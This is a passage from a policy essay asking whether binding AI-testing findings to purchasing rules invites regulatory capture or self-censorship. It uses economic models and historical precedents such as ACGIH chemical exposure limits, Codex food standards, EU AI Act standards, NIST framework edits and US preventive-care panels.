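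But the center does not gain protections automatically, so pressure could easily arrive years before the protections are in place. A legislature that writes a purchasing rule has to vote separately to give the center lawyers and appeal procedures, and an insurer that cites the center's findings has no obligation to the center. A larger budget also gives a hostile committee more funding to threaten.

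#### What capture theory adds

Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." His article became the founding text of capture theory, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A retrospective in ProMarket counts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

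The economist Sam Peltzman later gave a less absolute version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that even rules that improve health or safety can favor large firms. Small innovators find it harder than big drug companies to afford the trials that American regulators require, and the compliance costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. A big AI developer might likewise press a testing body for more demanding tests if it could pass them and its smaller competitors could not afford them.

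*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a situation closer to that of a testing center. A firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress relies on what the agency reports. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide evidence and say it found nothing. Outright bribes are uncommon, so the firm influences the agency mainly through the hope of a later job, personal friendships, silence about the agency's mistakes, and help for politicians with power over the agency.

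In the model, the testers stay honest only if compensating them for keeping quiet would cost the firm more than its stake. Suppose a favor worth $1 to the testers costs the firm $2 to provide. Congress must then reward the testers for an honest report with at least half the firm's stake. For M, that is $2 million when the stake is $4 million, and $50 million, or five times CAISI's annual allocation, when the stake is $100 million. Governments don't pay testers this way, so their remaining options are to make influence more expensive, for example through conflict-of-interest rules, or to reduce the stake.

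Laffont and Tirole conclude that the response to possible capture is to reduce the stakes. In their model, Congress does this by making its treatment of the firm depend less on the agency's report. An automatic trigger makes the firm's treatment depend entirely on the report.

They also give a reason to doubt that opposing groups restrain each other. In one version of the model, a polluting firm wants Congress to stay ignorant of its costs so that it can keep extra profit. Local environmentalists also want Congress uninformed, because it then settles for lower output and so for less pollution. Both groups gain if the agency hides what it knows, and the pressures "compound rather than cancel." M's developer and a federal agency that has already built its systems around M could similarly share an interest in keeping a report unpublished. A rival developer is a better counterweight because it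 wants unfavorable findings published. But it might also want false ones published, and the word "material" leaves more room for that than an accounting record does.

#### How much the theory proves

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. Such diagnoses often cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views and serve as a barrier between the railroads and the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that the letter is powerful but note that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter.

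The same goes for every calculation about M. The developer's motive is not evidence that the testers changed anything. There is some evidence from elsewhere that giving findings legal effect can change them, notably that regulatory use inflated credit ratings, but testing bodies differ from rating agencies in who pays them.

Carpenter and Moss identify other kinds of influence to look for. A company can threaten a regulator with political or legal retaliation without offering any favor. Regulators who deal with an industry every day may also start to think like the people in it without noticing. This shift seems especially relevant to AI testing, where the testers and the developers' staff share training, vocabulary and often former employers. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if the companies caused it deliberately and the public was worse off.

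### Why advice loses information

A finding can lose value even if nobody has lobbied to change it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much an informed adviser can convey to someone who wants a somewhat different decision. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple case that fits M easily.

Let the danger from M be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The testers know the number, but an official does not. The official wants the restrictions on M to match the danger, while the testers want them higher by b. If the official believed every number the testers reported, they would add b to the true one. The official would expect this and stop believing the numbers.

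The testers can still communicate with two words. They say "low" below some cutoff t and "high" above it, and the official responds with the midpoint of the range that word covers, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. The testers will stick to this cutoff only if they don't care which word they use when the danger is exactly t. Their preferred restriction, t + b, must then lie halfway between the official's two responses, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b. With b at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, so "high" covers everything from fairly mild to catastrophic. Once b reaches 0.25, the official learns nothing from either word. If the testers want lighter restrictions than the official does, the results are mirrored.

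The official loses detail here but isn't misled. A purchasing officer who knows that the center depends on developers for access can suspect that "limited help with a cyberattack" understates the finding. An automatic rule attaches the same consequence to the word "limited" however the testers came to choose it, so the purchasing list reflects effects of capture that an experienced official might have allowed for.

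Binding effect could also widen the disagreement that leads testers to shade results. Testers who only want to inform people have little reason to do so. But once a result decides whether a company keeps its federal sales, testers may have views about whether it deserves to, which would give them a reason. Shading would also make the report less useful to hospitals, researchers and foreign governments that read it but have no connection to the purchasing rule.

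### Softening a finding in advance

Self-censorship needs no lobbyist. A body may soften a finding because its own staff dread the consequence.

Suppose the testers think there is a probability q that M gives material help with a cyberattack. They could mistakenly condemn a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. If they consider both mistakes equally bad, they should publish the adverse finding whenever q is above 50%. If they consider a wrong condemnation nine times as bad as a wrong clearance, they should wait until q is above 90%. With the same test results, a model they judge 80% likely to be dangerous would therefore get an adverse report in the first case and a reassuring one in the second.

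The reply is that a link also makes it more harmful to clear a dangerous model, since agencies and insurers will rely on the clearance. That should push the threshold back down, possibly below where it started. Which mistake the testers fear more probably depends on whom they expect to hear from. A developer wrongly shut out of federal contracts knows it the same day and has lawyers to contest it. If the testers wrongly clear M, an attack may never come, or may come two years later through some other weakness.

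A higher threshold can be justified, since people should want more certainty before imposing a $100 million loss than before publishing a warning. But when a finding has automatic legal effect, the same report does both. If a center waits for 90% certainty before it writes "material", other readers who would have wanted a warning at 60% don't get one, unless the center also publishes its probabilities.

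Testers can also avoid the choice by putting M at the bottom of the queue, testing it only for biology, or calling the cyber results inconclusive. Or they might overstate the evidence to trigger the rule if they believed that M had no place on government computers and that the rule was the only way to remove it.

### Whether the damage exceeds the gain

Even a reader who accepts everything so far may favor automatic legal effect, because advice does little good when agencies ignore it. Suppose there are 100 accurate adverse findings, each of which would prevent one serious harm if agencies acted on it. If agencies act on 4% of them, four harms are prevented. Automatic effect would prevent all 100, or 50 if pressure ruined half the findings. But if agencies would have acted on 80% of the findings anyway, automatic effect would prevent fewer harms than advice once pressure ruined more than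 20.

This complicates the argument against automatic legal effect, because it raises the stakes most where officials ignore the advice, which is also where it could bring the most benefit. Where officials already follow most of the advice, it adds little to the stakes and brings little benefit.

The calculation makes the link between findings and legal effect look somewhat better than it is, because it treats a ruined finding as useless rather than harmful. A false clearance may lead a hospital to drop precautions it would otherwise have taken, and a false condemnation takes a good product off the market. Lost trust may be the greater harm, since readers who learn that pressure has ruined some of the center's reports cannot tell which ones.

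Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced it. They think weak capture is common and a reason to repair regulation, not abolish it. A legal link has to meet a higher standard, because the alternative is usually honest advice, not nothing. A mildly captured purchasing rule could be much better than having no testing center and still be worse than the center's old advisory reports.

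There is also a theoretical case for letting the experts decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a decision-maker who is short of information does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme. Automatic effect resembles delegating the decision to the testers, so these results count in its favor and against an intervening decision.

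The Crawford and Sobel example shows why. When the testers want a restriction 0.1 higher than the official does, the best available advice is so vague that the official's average squared error is about 0.031. If the testers set the restriction themselves, their bias makes it 0.1 too high every time, but the squared error is only 0.01.

But this comparison assumes that the gap stays at 0.1 after the handover. The argument against links is that the new power attracts people who will try to change what the testers want. If they push the gap above about 0.18, the official does worse than with the original advice. Handing over decisions can also change what experts investigate. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a paper in the American Economic Review, an expert who controls the decision gathers information that serves their own choice, while one who has to persuade someone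 else may gather information useful to both. Testers who make the final decision on M might skip an experiment that a skeptical purchasing officer would have asked for.

None of these models can show whether the damage exceeds the gain for a real body. That depends on how often people followed its advice before, how well its protections hold up, and how much harm its mistakes do.

### Separating the link from the controversy

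Legislatures tend to attach legal consequences to findings on subjects that are already contested. A body attacked after its findings become binding might have been attacked anyway, and the scandal that led to the law may also have prompted the attacks.

Research on capture has not handled this kind of problem well. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence "an open secret in the field", and in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) Carpenter describes generations of work that found only partial associations between agency decisions and private interests. Carpenter and Moss say that showing capture requires an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused part of the shift. This standard is sensible for capture but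 too narrow to cover everything a link might do. For example, it would exclude self-censorship, which can happen without any company acting.

The most useful comparison would be between one body's reports that have legal effect and its reports that don't. Suppose formal complaints about the center's reports on models sold to the government rise from 10 a year to 40 after the purchasing rule, while complaints about its reports on equally contentious models that the rule doesn't cover rise from 10 to 25. General controversy would explain about 15 of the 30 extra complaints about the covered models, and the rule perhaps the other 15. The count should start when the rule is first proposed, because lobbyists start work before it takes effect. The estimate may still be too low, because attacks on the center's competence provoked by the rule also damage its reports on models the rule doesn't cover.

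A developer with no federal customers has no direct reason to fight a purchasing rule, so if developers with and without federal customers joined a campaign equally, that would suggest the cause was controversy over AI rather than the rule. If complaints about the covered models fell back once findings no longer affected purchasing, while the public argument over AI went on as before, the link to purchasing would be the more likely cause.

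Showing that pressure changed the findings requires separate evidence, since complaints could increase without changing any report. It would be suspicious if results clustered just on the safe side of a legal threshold and had not done so before the threshold had consequences. An outside laboratory with no stake in the result could rerun a sample of the tests. The best evidence of self-censorship would be the center's own drafts. If the testers kept changing "material" to "limited" between draft and publication, only for models that the rule covered and without new results, controversy alone would be a poor explanation.

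## Technical standards written into law

Governments have given legal force to technical documents written outside government for decades. A boiler code or a limit on solvent fumes usually starts as advice from engineers or health specialists. Once a regulation cites the document, an inspector can fine a company for ignoring it. These cases are the closest precedent for making advice binding, but many of the documents were already valuable to industry before any law cited them.

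### How a document becomes law

A 1995 statute requires American agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards", which are written outside the government, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that uses a government standard instead must report why. OMB (2016) defines a consensus body in Circular A-119, its instructions to agencies. Interested parties must be able to take part, and no single interest may dominate. The body must hear procedural appeals, give people time to review drafts, and reach general agreement, though not unanimity. The circular lets agencies use other standards where no consensus standard would work.

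An agency that wants to incorporate a standard by reference in a regulation needs approval from the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules. The office approves one dated edition, and later editions have no legal effect until the agency amends its regulation. Under a 2014 rule, the agency must also summarize the document and explain how people can obtain it, because many standards are under copyright and cost money to read.

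The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, made recommendations on incorporation by reference in 2011. According to ACUS's *Incorporation By Reference*, OMB later used them as the basis for its guidance on public access, and the Federal Register's regulation implements several of them. Officials at both offices chose to adopt the recommendations, which had no automatic effect.

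In the European Union, the Commission asks a European standards organization to write a standard that specifies how to meet the general requirements of a law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to this "harmonized standard" meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can prove compliance another way, but it gives up that presumption. The standard's legal effect is not automatic, because the Commission can refuse to publish the reference if the standard is poor.

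Volunteers write most technical standards in the United States and Europe, and their employers usually pay their salaries and travel costs. Many of the organizations that run the committees depend on membership fees and sales of the standards. A large manufacturer can treat a committee seat as a business expense, while a patients' group has to raise the money. The US Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider whether fees and working methods exclude small businesses, public interest groups and the general public.

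The circular also encourages agencies to announce when they are considering joining a standards committee, so that the public knows the committee's standard may end up in regulation. This openness is sensible, but every affected company also learns from these announcements that the standard may soon matter more.

OMB also says that standards for units or methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that depend on less objective factors, a distinction that suits AI testing. A procedure for counting how often a model's safeguards fail is mostly a method of measurement. Choosing the failure rate at which a model counts as unsafe is a judgment about acceptable risk, and companies have much more reason to fight over that choice.

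### The hygienists' list

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. Since 1946 one of its committees has published "threshold limit values" for chemicals in workplace air. Each is a concentration to which the committee believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without harm.

When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without a public hearing or comment. OSHA issued about 425 exposure limits in 1971. According to *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988), these included virtually all of the 1968 list published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists. OSHA took the limits mainly from rules that already applied to government contractors, as a federal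 appeals court noted in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), but employers who had been free to ignore the limits now faced federal inspectors.

Castleman and Ziem, two independent consultants in occupational and environmental health, read the justifications that ACGIH published in 1986 for its limits. They judged that unpublished company letters, reports or phone calls had been important in setting the limits for 104 chemicals out of fewer than 600. For 15 of the 104, this material was the only basis. When they looked for the underlying documents, they found written copies of far less than half. Stokinger, the committee's former chairman, admitted that some of the information had arrived by phone.

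The count is clearer evidence of dependence on companies than of bias. Castleman and Ziem had no fixed rule for what counted as important, and they concede that other experts would have drawn up slightly different lists. Companies also held most of the data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated general workplace hazards, and state agencies had few staff and little money. Without company data, a committee would have had almost no data on some chemicals.

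#### Influence before 1971

The histories of individual chemicals are better evidence, and several begin before the limits became federal law. In 1966 the committee proposed cutting the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 50. The proposal relied largely on animal tests by Theodore Torkelson, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, who had recommended the same limit. Stokinger then met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, and they told him that industrial experience suggested the proposed limit was too low. At Torkelson's suggestion, the committee put off the change to wait for more experience.

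The old limit of 500 parts per million therefore stayed on the 1968 list, and OSHA later made it law. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumors at 50 parts per million. OSHA cut the legal limit to 1 part per million that year. The list's later legal effect cannot explain the pressure of 1966, but it did turn the result of that pressure into a federal rule.

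Companies already had reasons to care about the list. Castleman and Ziem (1994) recount in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* that in 1935 a group of industrialists planned "authoritative and approved standards" for dust that would help companies defend themselves against injury suits. They also quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of reporting data to ACGIH, particularly where the company thought a limit was too low. Governments in Europe and Asia were also copying the limits.

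#### Influence after the limits became law

Companies became more directly involved in 1970, when a Dow toxicologist joined the committee as a liaison member, with Torkelson as his alternate. James Morgan, a DuPont hygienist, followed in 1972. The committee often gave them the main responsibility for reviewing the evidence on their own employers' products. Castleman and Ziem later searched the committee's minutes and found that it had assigned more than 40 Dow products to Torkelson and another 20 products to two DuPont employees. The company members were officially nonvoting consultants, but their colleagues were unpaid and had 20 or 30 substances to cover at a meeting, so they could not check much of the consultants' work.

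The case of dimethyl sulfate suggests how this arrangement could affect a finding. DuPont was the only American producer. German authorities cut their limit to 0.01 parts per million in 1971, after animal studies found cancer and serious lung damage. Morgan was responsible for the substance on the American committee, which in 1977 set a limit ten times as high. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime committee member, had complained in 1975 that company representatives often proposed limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action.

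The timing only partly supports the theory that making limits binding attracts pressure. In 1969 Stokinger still called the chemical industry's contribution of data "pathetic", and a year later Dow had a place on the committee. But Dow had been building a relationship with the committee through the 1960s. Because OSHA's reference was static, a change to ACGIH's list after 1971 no longer changed the legal limit. Companies that pressed for lenient limits in the 1970s were more likely thinking of lawsuits and of regulators who consulted the current list when they wrote new rules.

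Legal force also brought the committee little protection. In the late 1980s its budget was $30,000 a year, most of it spent on travel and lodging for meetings. Members searched the literature in their own time and at their own or their employers' expense. ACGIH had no rule against assigning a chemical to someone whose employer made it.

#### The replies and an independent check

Stokinger defended the limits in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" where employers kept exposures at or below them. The committee's chairman at the time also maintained that the limits were health-based and derived from published science, but the committee had cited only unpublished company material for 15 of the chemicals.

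Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the defense against the committee's own sources. They collected the studies of human exposure that ACGIH cited in 1976 and kept those that reported the exposure and the number of people affected, which covered 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Among those exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered adverse effects, ranging from irritation to damaged health. A smaller analysis of the 1986 edition gave 14%.

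In the 1976 data, the number of people who became ill or irritated was almost uncorrelated with how far their group's exposure was above or below the limit (r² = 0.005, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The limits correlated much more closely with the concentrations measured in the cited workplaces and experiments (r² = 0.26 in 1976 and 0.61 in 1986). Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had set these limits at levels that industry seemed able to achieve.

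That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation alone does not establish it. Plants tend to handle very toxic chemicals at low concentrations, and an honest committee would also set low limits for those chemicals, so some correlation would appear even without industry influence. Both editions also date from after 1971, so the test cannot show that legal effect changed the committee's behavior. The committee had acknowledged as early as 1948 that it balanced health against cost to industry.

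According to Castleman and Ziem, ACGIH responded to the criticism of its sources in the early 1990s by rewriting its justifications to cite only published work, but it did not review the limits that had rested on the old material. For 85% of the substances whose texts it revised in 1991, nobody had scrutinized the limit for five years. Rappaport credited ACGIH in 1993 with formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem replied that a member who suspected a conflict only had to discuss it with the chairman, and that the public would never hear of it.

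### How static reference froze the limits

ACGIH kept revising its list after 1971, while OSHA had to go through a full rulemaking to change a legal limit. The agency had to offer a public hearing, answer objections and be ready to defend its evidence in court. By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for specific substances. Where it did complete a review, it sometimes went well below the hygienists, as in three of the cases Castleman and Ziem describe:

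| Substance | Legal limit from 1971 | Later ACGIH limits | OSHA's own later limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (parts per million) | 500 | 200 in 1971, 5 in 1977 | 1 in 1974 |
| Inorganic arsenic (micrograms per cubic meter) | 500 | 50 or 250 in 1977, depending on the workplace | 10 in 1978 |
| Inorganic lead (micrograms per cubic meter) | 200 | 150 by 1973 | 50 in 1978 |

These cases show that OSHA's slow procedure can produce a stricter limit than the expert committee's quick one. But they involve notorious hazards chosen by critics of ACGIH, so they don't show how the limits compare on average. OSHA never completed that procedure for hundreds of less prominent chemicals.

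In 1988 OSHA tried to update its limits in one step, proposing new ones for more than 400 substances. It chose substances for which ACGIH recommended a limit and OSHA had either a weaker one or none. The first comment period lasted 47 days, and a 13-day hearing followed. The final rule of January 1989 lowered 212 limits and created 164 new ones. About 350 of these 376 came straight from ACGIH's 1987 list, according to Castleman and Ziem. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule, but the government's own research institute for workplace health had criticized 98 of ACGIH's limits as too weak.

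Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had gathered too little evidence on each chemical and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also sued, arguing that the limits were systematically too lenient. In 1992 the court struck down the whole rule. The judges accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances at once, but held that each limit needed its own evidence of a significant risk and its own explanation.

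OSHA had adopted the old limits in 1971 without a hearing, but it now had to make a separate case for replacing each one. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice restoring those limits, OSHA wrote that many were out of date and "not sufficiently protective of employee health." Federal inspectors went back to enforcing them, while some of the 25 states with their own workplace safety programs kept enforcing the 1989 limits. Most of the 1971 limits were still in force in the 2020s.

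Freezing a standard can also protect it from later influence. In April 1968 the ACGIH committee decided to loosen its limit for tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, from 0.075 to 0.10 milligrams per cubic meter. It had received reassuring data from a DuPont employee, apparently by telephone, within the previous two days. ACGIH didn't formally adopt the change until 1970, so the legal limit, which came from the 1968 list, stayed at 0.075. Castleman and Ziem warned in 1988 that updating the legal limits to match ACGIH's list at the time would weaken protection against this compound.

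### A rule that followed the latest edition

OSHA also used the list in a dynamic reference. Its hazard communication rule required companies to warn workers about dangerous chemicals. A manufacturer could usually decide that an unfavorable study was unreliable, at the risk of a dispute with OSHA. But it had to treat a chemical as hazardous if the chemical appeared in the "latest edition" of ACGIH's list, as the D.C. Circuit (2007) explained. A private committee could therefore create a legal duty by adding a chemical to its list.

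Manufacturers objected that these updates bypassed the public rulemaking procedure. The statute allowed only 60 days to challenge a standard after OSHA issued it, and the court dismissed their case (*Appeals Court Sides With OSHA In Case Challenging Threshold Limit Values*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2007). Their complaint was reasonable, because anyone who waited for a harmful update would almost certainly have missed that deadline.

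Other companies sued the hygienists directly. A trade group for makers of brominated solvents and its allies tried to stop ACGIH from issuing limits for four substances, including silica and diesel exhaust. EHS Today's *Judge Upholds Right of ACGIH to Publish TLVs* reports that they also sued the Labor Department. This suggests that federal use of the list was part of their concern. A judge dismissed three of the four counts in March 2005. The remaining count, which accused ACGIH of deceptive trade practices because its limits allegedly lacked credible support, lasted until May 2008, EHS Today reported.

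The solvent makers' suit is clear evidence of pressure on a body whose list had automatic legal effect, though it did not stop ACGIH from publishing. They might have sued even if the list had no such effect, since a low limit can drive away customers and help injured workers in court. Yet even an unsuccessful suit that lasts more than three years could make a small association hesitate over its next limit.

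### Food standards and trade disputes

Two United Nations agencies founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards, such as limits on how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Governments could adopt or ignore the standards until 1995, when the new World Trade Organization (WTO) brought in an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement.

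Under the central provisions, which OMB quotes in its circular, members "shall base" their measures on international standards where these exist, but may set stricter rules if they have a scientific justification. For food safety, the agreement names Codex as the source of those standards. A country that conforms to Codex is presumed to comply with the agreement. A stricter country may have to defend its science before a WTO panel, and its trading partners may impose tariffs if it loses. The reference is dynamic, so a new Codex standard counts as soon as the commission adopts it.

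In July 1995, six months after the agreement took effect, Codex voted on limits for growth hormones in beef. The United States allowed farmers to use the hormones, while the EU banned meat from treated cattle. The commission had rejected the limits in 1991 and normally works by consensus, but this time it adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States challenged the European ban the next year, won in 1998, and then put tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

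The expert committee that advises Codex had judged the hormones safe, when properly used, in the 1980s. So the governments' vote changed after the agreement, but the scientific advice did not. That looks more like politicization than capture, although meat exporters had obvious reasons to lobby their governments. The 1991 vote is also an imperfect comparison, because trade negotiators were already working on the agreement.

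A similar fight took place over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States and Brazil wanted an international limit, while the EU and China, which banned the drug, did not. In 2012 Codex adopted a limit by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. The vote would have tied if one government had switched sides, so a single delegation's vote could be worth a lot to an exporter.

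Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen studied Codex before and after the WTO link and concluded in 2005 that it had changed how governments behaved there. Delegates had begun to negotiate with possible trade disputes in mind. This finding is closer to evidence of a causal effect than the votes are, because it concerns the consequences governments expected a standard to have for them. The two votes are famous partly because they are unusual, and Codex still adopts most standards by consensus.

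The link between Codex standards and WTO law is also weaker than headlines about the hormones case suggest. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a country can "base" a rule on a Codex standard without copying it, and they ruled against the EU because it lacked an adequate risk assessment. An importing country can therefore avoid a Codex standard by doing an adequate risk assessment of its own. If that option were cheap and reliable, governments would have less reason to fight over the standard.

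### Europe's unfinished AI standards

The EU's AI Act uses harmonized standards for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act sets requirements such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and the standards are supposed to specify what these requirements mean in practice. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021.

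Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in early 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. That share alone is weak evidence of capture, and there is no earlier period to compare it with. The Commission proposed the AI Act the year the committee began, so members could expect from the start that their drafts would have legal consequences.

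The committee's best-documented effect on the law so far has come from its delay in producing standards. The Commission formally requested them in 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the deadline. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, and companies protested that they could not prepare without standards. In late 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards and other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never arrived. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Duties for uses such as hiring now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery begin on August 2, 2028.

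Under the Commission's first proposal, delays in the committee's work could have delayed the start of the duties. A company that wanted the duties to start late could have gained by raising objections in committee, even if it never won an argument about the text. Nobody has shown that members held up the work on purpose, and the delay could have innocent causes, since volunteers from many countries had to agree on tests for a technology that kept changing. Fixed dates remove the incentive to stall only if people believe that legislators won't move the dates again.

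The EU has ways to resist a weak or late standard. The Commission can decline to cite it in the Official Journal, and a member state can formally object to it. If the standards organizations fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. That power gives the standards organizations a reason to finish, but using it moves the drafting from a body full of company employees to one run by political appointees.

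### Editing the NIST framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to have NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The administration gave this order openly, but it named topics to delete from technical advice without a finding that the advice was wrong. That makes the order politicization rather than democratic direction, even though federal law did not require anyone to follow the framework.

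When NIST revises its framework, the effect on a state law depends on how the law cites it. Suppose a state requires hospitals to follow the framework, and the 2023 edition includes advice to check whether a chatbot spreads false medical claims. If the law cites the 2023 edition, hospitals must keep checking even after NIST deletes that advice. If it cites the latest version, the duty ends the day NIST publishes the new text.

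Static reference would protect the state from this edit, but the standard in the law would become outdated, as OSHA's chemical limits did, unless legislators regularly updated the citation. Constitutional limits on handing lawmaking to private bodies don't settle the choice here, since NIST is a public agency.

A deletion matters less where a state has its own rule on the subject. If a statute separately forbids discrimination by AI systems, a company remains liable for discrimination whatever NIST removes, though the company loses some official advice on how to detect it. A deletion can affect a safe harbor more directly. The Texas safe harbor cites NIST's Generative AI Profile, which lists harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts among its risks. The White House order did not mention the profile, but if NIST made matching cuts to it, a company could qualify for protection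 with a narrower program.

Many newer bills would be less exposed to a single edit of NIST's text. Fryc finds that bills on advanced AI models in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska refer to national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" without naming NIST. If NIST's text became less detailed, a company or a court could rely on other standards. Two of the Illinois bills would also require that the same kinds of standard be considered in later amendments and rules. These vague references spread influence over what the law requires among more bodies, including some that industry runs.

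State laws that cited NIST's documents probably did not prompt the White House order. Colorado and Texas had already passed such laws, but the administration presented the revision as a way to keep AI free of ideological bias, a motive it would have had even if no state had cited the framework.

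## Health panels whose advice decides insurance coverage

Two American expert panels decide much of the preventive care that health insurers must pay for in full. The US Preventive Services Task Force has 16 volunteer members, who grade services such as cancer screening. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Both panels were purely advisory until Congress gave their advice legal effect years later, so one can compare the pressure on each before and after the change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary since February 2025, has replaced members of both. The replacements are weaker evidence than they seem that giving advice legal effect invites political interference, because Kennedy had quarreled with vaccine experts for years before he held office and might have gone after the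 panels anyway.

### How a grade becomes a free service

The Task Force judges whether a service does more good than harm for people without symptoms and assigns it a letter grade. It recommends services graded A or B, advises doctors to offer those graded C selectively, and advises against those graded D. A grade of I means that the evidence is insufficient to judge.

The Affordable Care Act added Section 2713 to the Public Health Service Act in 2010. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Coverage of preventive health services*, requires insurers and employers' health plans to cover any service with an A or B, the top two grades, in the Task Force's "current recommendations". They may not charge the patient any share of the cost. The duty is automatic, because no official has to approve the grade first, and the reference is dynamic, because the duty changes when the recommendations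 do.

Under the federal rule reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Coverage of Certain Preventive Services Under the Affordable Care Act*, a plan must start covering a newly recommended service in the first plan year that begins at least a year after the recommendation. The Task Force gave colorectal cancer screening a B grade for people aged 45 to 49 in May 2021, so a plan that renews every January had until January 2023 to cover it. The delay gives insurers time to prepare, but it doesn't give any official a chance to block the requirement.

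For vaccines, an official's decision comes between the panel's advice and the coverage requirement. Section 2713 requires only that an ACIP recommendation be "in effect", a phrase federal departments later defined by regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a recommendation takes effect once the CDC director adopts it, and the vaccine must also appear on the CDC's immunization schedules. The director or the health secretary can also reject ACIP's advice, modify it or issue different advice, according to the health policy group KFF's *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States*.

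Other programs have their own links to ACIP, and some leave out the director:

| Program | Linked since | What makes coverage compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for Children, which buys vaccines for uninsured and low-income children | 1993 | ACIP's own list |
| Most private insurance | 2010 | ACIP's recommendation, once the CDC director adopts it |
| Medicaid for adults who qualified under the 2010 expansion | 2010 | ACIP's recommendation, once the CDC director adopts it |
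| Medicare Part D, the drug benefit for older people | 2022 | ACIP's recommendation, once the CDC director adopts it |
| Traditional Medicaid for adults | 2022 | ACIP's recommendation alone |
| Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services | No link | Congress named four vaccines in the statute |

A single vote by the committee can thus be automatic for one patient and subject to an official's approval for another.

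### Mammograms and the first override

For its first quarter century, the Task Force gave doctors advice that no one was required to follow. It has made recommendations since 1984, according to *Role of the US Preventive Services Task Force* by its former chair Ned Calonge (2010). The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Coverage of Clinical Preventive Services* found that Medicare's coverage rules did not always match the Task Force's advice. The National Academies' *Clinical Preventive Services for Women* (2011) describes the Task Force's grades as guidance for primary care and "not intended to determine" what insurers should have to cover.

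In November 2009 the Task Force raised the age at which it recommended starting routine mammograms from 40 to 50, and advised screening every two years. It made these changes so that women would weigh the harms of earlier screening, such as false alarms, needless biopsies and treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble. It also lowered its grade for screening women in their forties from B to C. The American Cancer Society and other groups disagreed.

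The House had passed its health reform bill that same month, and the Senate passed its own in December. Under the bill that became law, a C grade would have left women in their forties without a guarantee of free mammograms. Congress therefore wrote an exception into section 2713. It restored the older B grade by defining the Task Force's current breast cancer screening recommendations as its latest ones "other than those issued in or around November 2009" (U.S. Code, 2011).

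The link to coverage may not have caused this pressure, even though the proposed law had raised the stakes by the time the Task Force published. Congress had stepped into the same dispute earlier, when no insurer had to pay for what a panel recommended. In January 1997 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. Within weeks the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution urging a federal cancer board to support them, and by March the National Cancer Institute had done so. The link does explain why the 2009 response took the form of an exception to a coverage rule, since without the link there would have been no rule to make an exception to.

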